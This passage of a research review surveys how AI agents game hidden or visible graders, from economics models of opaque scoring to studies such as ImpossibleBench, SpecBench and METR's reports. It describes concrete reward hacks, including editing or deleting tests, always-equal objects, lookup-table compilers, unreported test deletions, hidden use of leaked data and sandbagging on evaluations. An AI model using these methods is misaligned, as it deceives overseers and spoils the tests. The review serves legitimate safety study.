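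The bank gets this benefit only if it chooses its rule and its list of possible rules together. Hikri and Rosenfeld also tested a rule that they had trained for full disclosure and then made vague, using employment records from Alabama and again simulating the gaming. As they made the rule vaguer, its accuracy quickly fell to 50%, no better than a coin toss. A designer who builds a good public grader and then hides parts of it could have the same problem.

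### The economic case for opacity

Keeping a scoring rule secret can also change how people divide their effort. In 1830, the philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued that candidates for the civil service would have to study every topic if they did not know which ones the examination would cover. More recently, critics of public performance targets for English hospitals have proposed making assessments more random for the same reason. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) analyses the idea with a model of an employee who has two tasks.

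The employer wants both tasks done and gains more from balanced effort than from the same total effort on one task. The employee finds one task easier, but the employer does not know which. The employee's cost of effort is ½(*e* + *λe′*)², where *e* is effort on the easier task, *e′* is effort on the harder one, and *λ* is greater than 1. The employer cannot see effort directly, so pay depends on measured performance.

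If a public rule pays equally for both tasks, the employee does only the easier one. The employer could correct this by paying more for the harder task, but would have to know which task the employee finds harder. Letting employees choose between two contracts does not help, because they can choose the one that pays more for the task they find easier. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of public contracts that pay in proportion to performance on each task will get both types of employee to work on both tasks.

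Their opaque alternative uses a coin toss to decide which task counts for more. The employee knows the two possible pay rules and the odds, but has to choose how to work before learning the result. In the simplest version, only one task counts. Someone who produces ten units on one task and none on the other gets paid for either ten units or nothing, while someone who produces five of each gets paid for five either way. A risk-averse employee, who will accept somewhat lower average pay to avoid uncertainty, has a reason to balance the two.

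In this version, as long as the employee does some of each task, the difference in effort is

*e − e′ = ln(λ)/(rβ)*,

where *r* measures risk aversion and *β* is the rate of pay. Suppose the harder task costs 20% more effort (*λ* = 1.2) and *β* is 1. An employee with a risk aversion of 4 puts 0.23 units of effort into the easier task and 0.19 into the harder one. With a risk aversion of 1, the split is 0.31 to 0.12. Below about 0.4, the employee ignores the harder task altogether, just as under the public rule.

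An employer who keeps the scoring rule secret has to pay risk-averse employees more to accept an uncertain wage. Ederer and colleagues find that secrecy is most likely to be worthwhile when employees only slightly prefer one task, strongly dislike risk, and work for someone who highly values balanced effort across the two tasks. Small measurement errors, or errors that tend to occur together on both tasks, also favor secrecy. A public contract is better if the employer knows which task the employee finds easier, if the employee is not risk-averse enough to do both tasks under a secret contract, or if balance matters too little to outweigh the employee's preference.

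This is a narrow case for secrecy. The employer keeps only the coin toss secret, and the method prevents employees from neglecting tasks that the employer already knows how to measure, but not tasks that the employer forgot to include. Ederer and colleagues also exclude complicated public contracts from the comparison because they are hard to describe and understand. If employers could use any contract, some public one would always provide the same incentives as the coin toss at a lower cost.

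### Which assumptions carry over to AI systems

Human risk aversion mostly does not carry over to AI. Standard reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise its average score, so a coin toss between two scoring rules has the same effect as a public rule that averages them. In Ederer and colleagues' model, a risk-neutral agent puts all its effort into the easier task in both cases.

The objection to complicated contracts does not apply to AI agents either, since a program can compute a complicated reward as easily as a simple one. Designers who want a coding agent to write correct and readable code can score both qualities and set the reward to the lower score. An agent that scores 10 and 0 earns 0, and one that scores 5 and 5 earns 5. This encourages the agent to balance the two qualities even if it knows the rule and is not risk-averse.

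Secret draws are still useful when measuring everything would take too many resources, as with the grader that secretly checks four of ten known requirements. They can deter even an agent that is indifferent to risk from skipping a requirement, because doing so lowers its average score.

People and language models also differ in how much extra effort gaming takes. A loan applicant has to spend money or time to change their details, so a bank can deter gaming by setting a high bar or leaving applicants unsure of the rule. A language model may need no more work to write a patch that exploits a gap in the tests than to write an honest one, and often needs less.

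The harm to honest candidates does carry over to AI agents, and it may be worse in training. Someone a bank wrongly rejects loses a loan, but when a grader fails a sound patch over a requirement the agent couldn't have known about, training also makes the agent less likely to write such patches in future. Designers can avoid this by telling the agent every requirement, even if the tests stay hidden. Zhang and colleagues did so by adding missing requirements to the issues.

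A trained model can also resemble Shao and colleagues' applicants, who keep responding to rules that no longer apply. If developers quietly replace a set of tests, the model keeps habits from the old tests, including some that the new tests penalise. Further training can correct these habits even if the model has no information about the change, because the scores come from the new tests, but a model that has finished training gets no such correction.

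In these models, people game a rule only because of what they believe about it. An applicant who never thinks about the bank's rule leaves their details alone, so if a bank could keep applicants from forming any beliefs about its rule, none would game it. But a coding agent could still learn an exploit, because training can reinforce one even if the agent has no beliefs about the tests.

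## Experiments that hide the tests or change beliefs about the grader

Researchers can measure the effect of hiding tests by comparing how often a coding agent cheats when it can read them and when it can't. They can also keep the tests the same and change what the agent believes about its grader. Most experiments of both kinds date from 2025 and 2026.

### Tests that contradict the task

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, compared readable and hidden tests on tasks that no honest agent can pass. They took 103 programming puzzles from LiveCodeBench and 349 real software bugs from SWE-bench, then had a language model alter the tests to contradict the written task. In one puzzle, the agent has to count certain integers between 10 and 20. The right answer is 2, but the altered test requires 3. Another version keeps the original test and adds a contradictory copy, so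 the same call has to return two different values. The researchers instructed agents to stop and report a faulty test instead of working around it, so any pass means that the agent cheated.

When models could read and edit the tests, they often cheated on the software bugs. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the bugs whose tests had one altered value and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but on only 2.9% of the puzzles whose tests had one altered value. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that checked for the test's input, counted how many times the test had called it, or redefined equality so that a comparison always succeeded.

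Hiding the tests cut cheating on the software bugs to near zero. It also lowered the models' pass rates on the original, solvable bugs, probably because, as Zhang and colleagues found, tests often contain requirements that the issue leaves out. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored those pass rates. It also stopped most cheating by Claude Opus 4.1, which had relied mainly on editing tests, but models still wrote code that recognised the test's input.

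The near-zero result is largely due to the benchmark's design. To pass the puzzle about integers without seeing the test, an agent would have to return 3 for one particular input and correct answers for all the others. Even an agent determined to cheat would have no reason to pick that input or that number, so it would be very unlikely to guess the deliberately wrong answer. No hack can pass ImpossibleBench just by leaving something out, as the pandas patch did when it ignored an option, because every pass requires the agent to match something false.

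A few agents passed without seeing the tests. Zhong and colleagues report that most of them seem to have made their solutions general enough to accommodate unexpected tests. One of GPT-5's hacks shows how this could work, although GPT-5 could see the tests when it wrote it. A test required an error code to equal two different strings, so GPT-5 created an object that counted as equal to any string. That object would also pass if the test were hidden, but an agent that had not seen the contradiction would rarely think to write it.

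Measures other than secrecy also reduced cheating. On the puzzles with contradictory tests, changing the instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. On the software bugs, letting agents stop and ask for human help cut it from 54% to 9%, though honest performance fell slightly. This option reduced cheating much less for Claude Opus 4.1.

### Hidden tests on tasks that can be solved

A fairer experiment on the effect of hiding tests uses tasks that can be solved honestly and hidden tests that are meant to be correct. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave agents 154 hard LiveCodeBench puzzles in a folder with a test script and most of the test cases. It withheld 30% of each puzzle's cases, up to ten, without telling the agents. An agent could cheat by copying the visible answers into its code or by editing the script.

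Blatant cheating was rare on the 145 puzzles with clear specifications. GPT-5 copied answers once, Claude Sonnet 4 did so three times, and Gemini 2.5 Pro altered the test script once. In nine other puzzles, the tests rejected some valid answers or broke the puzzle's rules, and GPT-5 copied answers on four of these. On the clear puzzles, none of the solutions with copied answers passed the hidden cases, as expected, because a list of known answers doesn't help with new questions.

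The hidden cases were worse at catching partial solutions. On 30 of the clear puzzles, Claude Sonnet 4 submitted a program that did not solve the problem in general. Such a program might solve small inputs properly but return a fixed guess for large ones. Six of the 30 passed every visible case, and three of those six also passed every hidden case. Gabor and colleagues attribute this to a poor spread of test cases. They had drawn the hidden cases at random from the same collection as the visible ones, so the two sets had the same gaps. Three programs are a small sample, but they are direct examples of how a flaw shared by all the tests can remain when some of the tests are hidden.

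*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) evaluates agents on building 30 complete systems, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check each feature separately, while the hidden tests combine features in ways the specification already requires. The "reward hacking gap" is the share of visible tests a program passes minus the share of hidden tests it passes.

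Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap between visible and hidden scores grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the system. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, and some small projects also had large gaps.

The most flagrant case involved a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a machine. An agent using OpenAI's Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a table of 2,900 lines. The agent's own compiler only looked up each test program in this table and printed the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones,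 but the search procedure ranked programs by their visible scores, so it chose the table.

If the procedure had ranked them by hidden scores, it would have kept the genuine compiler. But the hidden tests would then have become the implemented reward, and any flaws they shared with each other would have mattered. SpecBench does not cover that case, because nothing in it optimises the hidden score. It uses the hidden tests to estimate the intended reward and to show how badly the visible tests measure it.

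The gap also includes failures that involve no exploit. One database program passed all its visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones because each feature worked alone but could not share information with the others. Such failures were much more common than deliberate exploits, which were rare. When Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent could do the work once it could see that the work would be tested. On the compiler task, the same change widened the gap by 25 points. Showing an agent more of what it will be graded on seems to help only if it is able to do the work but doesn't know what is required.

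### When the agent can go looking

Hiding tests works only if agents can't find them, and agents with access to a computer sometimes search for them. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, simulated a leak on 89 tasks that agents carry out at a command line. They copied each task's normally hidden tests and reference solution into a folder called "admin" and installed monitors that recorded any access to the files.

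| Model | No warning | Told a vulnerability may exist | Told not to access tests or solutions | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

The figures are the share of runs in which the agent opened the planted files. A general warning reduced this behaviour in most models, and a specific prohibition nearly eliminated it in four of the five. In one run, GLM-5.2 reasoned that an order not to read the files did not forbid running them. In the runs with a general warning, half of the first accesses came in the first quarter of the agent's work, so opening the files was often not a last resort.

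The rates without a warning are harder to interpret, because an agent that read the tests may not have understood that they were meant to be secret. Roth and colleagues say a note in the folder indicated that agents should stay out, but the text they print only explains what the folder contains. In one run, Claude Opus 5 said in its final report that it had read the tests, and it offered to redo the work without them.

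Roth and colleagues also ran four of these models, all except Gemini, on the two older benchmarks. The models cheated on 78% to 100% of the ImpossibleBench tasks but at most 2% of the EvilGenie ones. This is probably because ImpossibleBench tasks can be passed only by cheating, while a capable model can usually solve an EvilGenie puzzle honestly. A low rate of cheating on solvable tasks may therefore be a poor guide to what the same model would do when honest work fails.

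### A safety score the agent never sees

An experiment can also hide the intended reward. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) adapts a set of small grid games into text for language models to play. Each game gives the agent an observed reward and keeps a hidden score for whether it behaved as the designers wanted. In one game, a shortcut crosses a forbidden tile. The agent loses observed reward for using it only when a supervisor is present, but the hidden score counts the violation either way. Without any training on this game, GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on the observed reward and 13.4 on the hidden score.

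The researchers then trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward alone. Before training, the models did badly on both measures and showed no such gap. In a boat race that rewards crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, the two larger models learned to step back and forth over one tile. Their observed reward rose to about 22 while their hidden score stayed near zero, compared with about 50 for a boat that completes laps.

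None of this required a model of the hidden score. The language models went for the nearest source of reward and never tried to complete a lap, so GRPO had no completed laps to reinforce. Giving credit for individual steps, prompting the models to explore and adding randomness to their choices all failed to fix this in the games where Çağatan and Zhao tried them. Here the hack was easier to find than the honest policy, though a designer who relies on secrecy would hope for the opposite.

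The prompts did not state the purpose of the games, so some of these failures may be misunderstandings. Telling one large model to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9 to 22. A related model that reasons at length before each move scored 48 without that instruction. Good scores could also be accidental. In another game, the reasoning model scored well for not resisting shutdown because it mistook the shutdown tile for an item to collect.

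### Changing what a model believes

When a test is hidden, the agent must also guess what the grader rewards, and some experiments vary what it believes about this. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of text in the prompt describes a grader that rewards even ones. A copy of OpenAI's o3 model saved late in training answered 4.

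*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports many variations on this prompt. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than an early one or the released version of o3. It followed hints about a "reward", and increasingly those about a "score" or "grade", but not those about a "cost" or "loss", so it was not simply obeying any conspicuous text. It even followed a hint written in Brainfuck, a notoriously unreadable programming language, after decoding it step by step. In some runs it still followed the hint when the prompt called this misaligned or warned that a person would review its reasoning. It sometimes concluded that the warning was a bluff.

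A model may suspect a trap when the prompt contains a hint about the grader. When a prompt set a grader's preference against a user's, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and wrote the code the user wanted. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore gave the model a belief about the grader by training it further on thousands of documents they had generated. These were fictional memos, articles and blog posts that treated a claim about the grader as fact. They described what the grader preferred but never showed a model acting on it, so the model had no behaviour to imitate.

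A single belief was not enough. If a model learns that graders prefer one style of code and starts using it, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like that style as well. The researchers saw this happen. A model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a style, decided that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. They therefore trained two copies of each model on matched sets of documents. In one, the grader prefers a feature *f* and a rival authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers its opposite. In the other, the preferences are reversed. The grader gap is

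*gap = R(grader prefers f, rival prefers not-f) − R(grader prefers not-f, rival prefers f)*,

where *R* is the share of the model's programs that contain the feature. If the first copy uses the feature in 90% of its programs and the second in 20%, the gap is 70 points. A model that ignores both authorities has a gap of zero, and one that sides with the rival has a negative gap.

The features were trivial style choices, such as whether a program builds a list in one line or with a loop. Højmark and colleagues measured them at four checkpoints of an o3 training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, whichever other authority they compared it with. They used log-odds instead of percentages for this comparison so that features already near 0% or 100% would still count. Gaps between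 the other authorities changed much less. The increase was clear on short programming tasks but uncertain on more realistic ones, and was measured in one training run.

Another experiment gave the model a more serious choice. It had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could finish its task only by using that tool. After reading that the grader rewarded finished tasks and the leadership wanted honesty, the late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time. After reading that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted finished tasks, it did so 9% of the time. The early checkpoint broke its promise 40% of the time in the first case and 24% in the second.

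The 87% was close to the late checkpoint's rate before it had read any documents, so the belief that graders reward finished tasks added little. The belief that they reward honesty removed most of the promise-breaking. This is a problem for secrecy as a defence, because a model that knows nothing definite about its grader can still have a default guess. This one already behaved much as if the grader wanted the task finished above all else, and telling it that the grader valued honesty worked better than telling it nothing.

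Training that rewards hacking strengthens the effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks until they learned to pass by editing the test files. The average grader gap on the list-building feature was 86 points for the model based on gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original, and 15 points for the model based on Kimi K2.5, compared with 2 for the original. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so at least the first model seems to have learned something broader than how to edit them.

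The size of a gap is less reliable than a change in it. Højmark and colleagues checked their method on three models trained to please a known authority. The method usually identified the right authority, but the model trained to please users was measured as slightly favoring the grader in three of four evaluations. Some documents may also be more persuasive than others, which could bias every gap in one direction but wouldn't explain why the gap grows during training. A gap near zero could mean either that the model doesn't try to please the grader or that the documents failed to change its beliefs.

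### Biases the model was told about

Højmark and colleagues tested beliefs about style and honesty. An experiment at Anthropic in 2025 concerned beliefs about flaws in the grader itself. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about 52 biases in reward models, the neural networks that score a chatbot's answers in training. According to the documents, for example, reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate, whether or not it belongs there. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases, using demonstrations followed by reinforcement learning, and left out the other five. (They built it as a challenge for teams of auditors, who had to find out what was wrong with it.)

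Reading the documents alone did not make the model exploit the biases much more than before. After training on the 47, it also exploited the five it had never practised. It learned new biases from news articles in its prompt, too. If an article reported that reward models favoured code blocks, the model was more likely to put one in its answer to an unrelated question. It did this much less when the article attributed the same preference to another group, such as mathematicians. Models that had the same training without the documents showed much less of this behaviour.

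Training gave the model a habit of exploiting whatever it believed about its grader, and the documents supplied those beliefs, so the model exploited each new one without any further reward. Hiding the rule removes one source of such beliefs but leaves the habit in place. The five extra fictional biases had no effect on the scores from the grader used in training, so the experiment shows that the model was willing to hack an unseen grader, but not that it could succeed.

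In all these studies, the researchers supplied the belief. The model did not have to notice that graders overrate chocolate, or work out from a few failed patches what a secret set of tests leaves out. An agent facing a truly hidden reward would have to discover such flaws itself before any of this behaviour could raise its reward, and secrecy is supposed to prevent that discovery. The experiments show how a model acts on a belief about the grader, but not how often it would form a correct one on its own.

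EleutherAI has come closer to testing discovery. Its collection of about 750 coding problems includes graders with 26 kinds of flaw. One grader calculates the correct outputs from the same inputs it passes to the agent's program, so the program can change the inputs to ones with known answers. The problem descriptions contain clues disguised as specifications, logs or error messages, and a model could in principle deduce the flaw from them. The researchers fine-tuned models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13.

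When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the unfamiliar ones. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS models still exploited about 25%, while Qwen's rate fell below 5%. So these models could sometimes infer a flaw from indirect evidence. Fine-tuning mostly made them more reliable at exploits they could already find. However, the clues were planted, and a careful designer of a secret grader would try not to leave any.

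### Learning from a teammate's cheat

Agents that work together can also learn about a grader by seeing how it treats each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, mostly running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. The agents worked on ImpossibleBench puzzles with one wrong expected answer. They could read and run the faulty test, but the instructions forbade them to write code aimed at it and let them abandon the task. Only 7% of agents working alone cheated. Among agents who could open a record of their teammates' submissions and saw a cheat there marked "accepted", 94% cheated.

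The agents may have inferred from the label that the grader tolerated cheating, or they may have imitated a method that worked. Some of the results favour inference. Vaid told one group of solitary agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, but gave them no cheat to copy. Thirty of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 in teams that had an empty record and no such statement. Agents also cheated more after seeing six honest teammates fail (14%) than when the record was empty (0%). Copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents read that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat.

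But 68% is a high rate of copying for a method recorded as punished. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway. Removing the "accepted" and "rejected" labels from the record only reduced the number of cheats from 81 in 84 to 74. These results suggest that much of the effect comes from seeing how to cheat. Every cheat that Vaid checked in the first experiment was original code, but an agent can take an idea from an example without copying its code.

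Neither explanation is sufficient alone. If the agents were only imitating, the labels would not have mattered, and if they cared only about the grader's verdict, they should have avoided a method labeled as rejected. The agents could also run the visible tests and see that a "rejected" cheat passed, which may have weakened the label's effect. The practical risk for a secret grader is similar under either explanation. An agent that finds an exploit by chance can pass it to others that would not have found it, and hiding the rule doesn't prevent this if the agents can see each other's work.

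The information did not affect every model. Vaid showed Claude Opus 5.5 an accepted cheat in 84 runs, and in all 84 the model reported the faulty test instead of using the cheat.

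## What has been observed in the training and testing of frontier models

In most of these experiments, researchers gave a model a belief about its grader or planted something for it to find. In ordinary training and testing, models form their own beliefs about the grader, and some developers and outside evaluators have published what they saw. Their observations come closer to the conditions in which a designer would hide a reward, but the cases differ in many ways, so it is often unclear what caused a hack.

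### When the model can see the scorer

METR is a non-profit that tests how well AI models work on their own. In June 2025, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* compared how often an early version of OpenAI's o3 hacked on two collections of tasks. The model hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a large set of mostly software tasks, and in roughly 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a smaller set of AI research problems. On one RE-Bench task, it hacked in every run.

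On RE-Bench, o3 could read the entire scoring function. METR suggests that this made the function easier to bypass and may also have given the model the idea of bypassing it. If so, hiding the function would help in both ways. METR's two other explanations are that the RE-Bench tasks may be harder and that they use different scaffolding, the software that lets a model run commands and see the results. Difficulty is a serious alternative explanation because models also cheated far more on ImpossibleBench, where honest work could not pass, than on puzzles they could solve.

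METR also searched for hacks differently in the two collections. On RE-Bench, its staff looked for suspiciously high scores, then read every run in the three groups of tasks where they had found hacking. Looking for high scores doesn't work on HCAST, where no score can exceed 1, so METR had another language model read the transcripts and flag suspicious ones for people to check. Reading every run probably turned up more hacks on RE-Bench, but is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If o3 hacked equally often on both, the language model must have missed about 98% of the hacks on HCAST.

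Some of o3's hacks depended on details of the scorer. When asked to write a fast program for a graphics processor, o3 wrote code that searched the running scorer for the correct answer it had already computed, then returned that answer. The code also disabled a step that the scorer needed to time the program accurately. An agent that had never seen the scorer would have had trouble writing this code. Another hack returned an object that counted as equal to anything the scorer compared it with. An agent could write that one with little more than a guess that the scorer compares two values.

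o3 did not hack because it misunderstood what people wanted. METR asked it ten times whether its plan for the graphics program matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On another task, telling it not to cheat made almost no difference. It still planned a hack in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt presented the work as helping scientists. METR also points out that o3 received no reward for its scores on these tests, and takes the behaviour as evidence of what o3 had learned in training.

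### Guessing at a grader

In March 2026, OpenAI published a study of how such reasoning developed during o3's training. It covers a period of reinforcement learning meant to improve the model's abilities, before any safety training. Over this period, the model did more metagaming, which is reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the task as described.

One test gives the model an impossible software task to see whether it will claim to have finished. The model considered whether "hidden tests" would run after it submitted its work and catch its workaround. In another test, which tempts the model to falsify a log, the model speculated that a language model might be scoring how believable its answer was, or that the training environment might be checking for certain keywords.

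OpenAI measured the change on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The share of responses in which the model said it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this part of its training included no alignment tests. That share stayed at zero on tests of ability, but the broader category of metagaming rose on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning does not explain the increase, because in the log test metagaming rose steadily while the length of the model's reasoning barely changed. The model also became more likely to search its surroundings for a grader it assumed was there.

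A model can metagame even when it is wrong about what earns reward. OpenAI gives the example of a model that correctly recognises a test of its alignment but concludes that the grader rewards following every instruction, when the test was designed to see whether it would refuse a dangerous one. In a test where it filled in a survey for a safety board, the model considered a growing range of ideas about what would earn reward. Its rate of misbehaviour rose and fell but ended close to where it began.

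OpenAI also observed a very low rate of successful reward hacking in the training environments throughout training. This is some of the better evidence for keeping the reward function secret, because the model thought more and more about its graders without visibly getting better at exploiting them. It doesn't explain why training encouraged this thinking. OpenAI suggests that reasoning about feedback is useful for earning reward in general, which need not involve cheating. For example, a programmer who expects hidden tests may check unusual inputs more carefully.

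The model's later training, which included safety training, had very different effects on different tests. These are the shares of responses with metagaming at the end of the period OpenAI studied and in the released version of o3:

| Test | Before later training | Released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to have finished an impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Deliberately doing badly on a test of ability | 23.5% | 54.5% |
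| Falsifying a log | 54.9% | 2.7% |

In the second test, the model learned that a high score would stop OpenAI from deploying it. The share of responses in which it misbehaved rose from 1.7% to 10.8%, and metagaming rose too. In the log test, misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. This may not be a real improvement, because OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had stopped reasoning about graders or had only stopped writing that reasoning down.

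Metagaming was rare in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with Codex, its coding agent, and in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. The samples came from different models, so the two rates are not comparable.

### Grader awareness that stays out of the text

Anthropic has looked for reasoning about graders that a model does not write down. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's testing published in April 2026, Anthropic described two cases from training. It had used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions in English. (The tool sometimes invents things, so its output needs other evidence to support it.)

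In the first case, the instructions ruled out macros, Python and scripts. The model used macros anyway and added a line at the top of its code that set an unused variable, "No_macro_used", to true. According to the translations, the model was representing the line as a signal to possible checkers and was also guessing which features of the file the grader would inspect. The trick took only one line, so it could be worth trying even on a poor guess about the grader.

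In the second case, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke a sixth test, so it deleted that test's file, then reported success without mentioning the deletion. The prompt had revealed that a grader existed by saying that most of the reward came from making the failing tests pass. But the translations also included a worry about losing reward for deleting tests, a possible penalty the model must have inferred. Anthropic called this kind of hidden reasoning rare and did not test whether it had influenced the model's actions in either case.

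Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, measured the phenomenon more systematically. Researchers chose 50 random points in each coding transcript, translated the model's internal activity at those points, and had another Claude model judge the results. They called awareness of a grader "nominal" if the model only registered that the grader existed, and "exploitative" if it was considering how the grader would interpret its actions. The version they studied differed from the released one.

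Anthropic had already sorted its coding environments by how likely a model was to exploit the graders, some of which are language models. Both kinds of awareness were more common in the high-risk environments, and the exploitative kind occurred almost only there. In those environments awareness also rose during training, though the nominal kind rose more. The model rarely mentioned this awareness in its text. Anthropic found similar reasoning, to a somewhat lesser degree, in an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8.

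This pattern suggests that the model could tell from the task whether pleasing a grader might be worthwhile. Hiding the reward function is supposed to prevent this kind of partial knowledge. But Anthropic had sorted the environments partly by their prompts and objectives, so the model may have been reacting to a familiar kind of request without noticing any weakness in the grader.

When the researchers then suppressed the internal activity associated with grader awareness, the model became less likely to flag minor decisions as judgement calls, advertise its own good conduct, or declare that it was following the user's instructions. Its reward also fell, so grader awareness had been raising its score, mainly by changing how it presented its work. The researchers saw little effect on the solutions themselves.

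Grader awareness was low in transcripts from real use within Anthropic. When researchers rewrote training prompts to look more like real use, the model's presentation habits became less common and its reward fell, but grader awareness fell only modestly. Something else in the training prompts must also have been triggering those habits.

### A reward for goblins

A model can also pick up a habit from a flawed reward, apparently without thinking about the grader. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example in which the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly put goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched.

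ChatGPT's frequent mentions of goblins were caused by a reward meant to encourage a playful style in its optional "Nerdy" personality. OpenAI compared answers to the same problems with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward gave higher scores to the answers that contained them. The designers did not know that the reward favoured these words. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as ChatGPT's other responses.

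Creature metaphors were a blind spot in the reward function, and trial and error was enough to find it, without a model of how the reward worked. The search was easy here because language models sometimes mention goblins even when they aren't rewarded for it.

OpenAI's account describes no planning by the model. This is only weak evidence that there was none, because OpenAI compared words and scores and did not look for reasoning about graders. The way the habit spread is stronger evidence. As mentions of goblins rose in training samples with the Nerdy prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without it, where the reward did not apply. A model that was using goblins to score well with one grader should have dropped them when the prompt indicated that this grader was absent.

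OpenAI also reused some of its models' answers as training examples, which reinforced the habit. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause. The company removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. As a temporary fix, it told GPT-5.5 in Codex not to talk about goblins.

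### When a guess about the test pays off

Deliberate attempts to get around a test can succeed even when the model knows little about it. BrowseComp is a test of whether a model can find obscure facts on the web. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) summarises Anthropic's examination of Claude Opus 4.6's work on the test. The model sometimes worked out which test it was taking, then used the internet to look for the answers and decode them. Anthropic documented two successful attempts and sixteen failures.

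The model only needed to recognise the test and guess that someone had put the answers online. It did not need to know how the grader compared answers or what the other questions were. It succeeded in one of nine attempts. If an exploit takes 0.05 in effort and honest work takes 0.3, as in the earlier example of a coding agent, an exploit that works one time in nine is the better choice only if honest work has less than about a 36% chance of passing. A low success rate may therefore deter a model that expects to find the answer honestly, but a model that is stuck may still try the exploit.

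METR saw a similar guess fail in a task that involves building a system to solve programming-contest problems. The agent often assumed that it had access to the answers and wrote code to read them, but there were none. METR counted these runs as reward hacking because the behaviour looked like something the model had learned from hacking in training, though it acknowledged that trying to read answers that don't exist may not be cheating. An agent's expectation that it can find the answers can be reasonable in general but wrong for a particular test.

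BrowseComp shows that a partial model can be enough, but it is not an example of a flawed scoring rule. The rule rewarded correct answers, and the AI found a way to get them that the designers had not intended. Designers could prevent this by keeping the answers out of reach, and the sixteen failures show that guessing where to look is often not enough. But according to Rogero, several other AIs obtained hidden tests or answers in 2026.

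### Hacks that nobody counts

All these figures depend on someone noticing the hack. When METR's staff read every run in a group of tasks, they found far more hacking than when they had checked only the high-scoring runs, because many of the attempts had failed.

METR compared its two methods of finding hacks, a language model and a search for high scores, on a set of runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both methods found two of the same hacks. The language model found two more and the search for high scores found one more, for a total of five. The language model therefore found two of the three hacks that the search for high scores found. If it found two-thirds of all hacks, its four would imply a total of six, and both methods would have missed one. The true number could well be higher, because a hack subtle enough to escape one method may also be more likely to escape the other.

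Successful hacks can be just as hard to detect. Anthropic lowered Claude Opus 4.6's best single-agent BrowseComp score from 83.97% to 83.73% after an improved check found three unintended solutions that the first check had missed. In a multi-agent version of the test, the new check flagged eleven such solutions. When Anthropic blocked the leaked answers and reran those problems, the agents still got eight of the eleven right, so a correct answer did not show how they had found it.

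In tests on its own computer systems, Anthropic found that every Claude model it tried occasionally hid that it had seen data it had been told not to use. The models were less likely to admit using the data when the tests described this as cheating. Claude Mythos 5 was about as dishonest as the others in its concealment, but it volunteered that it had seen leaked information much more often than earlier models did.

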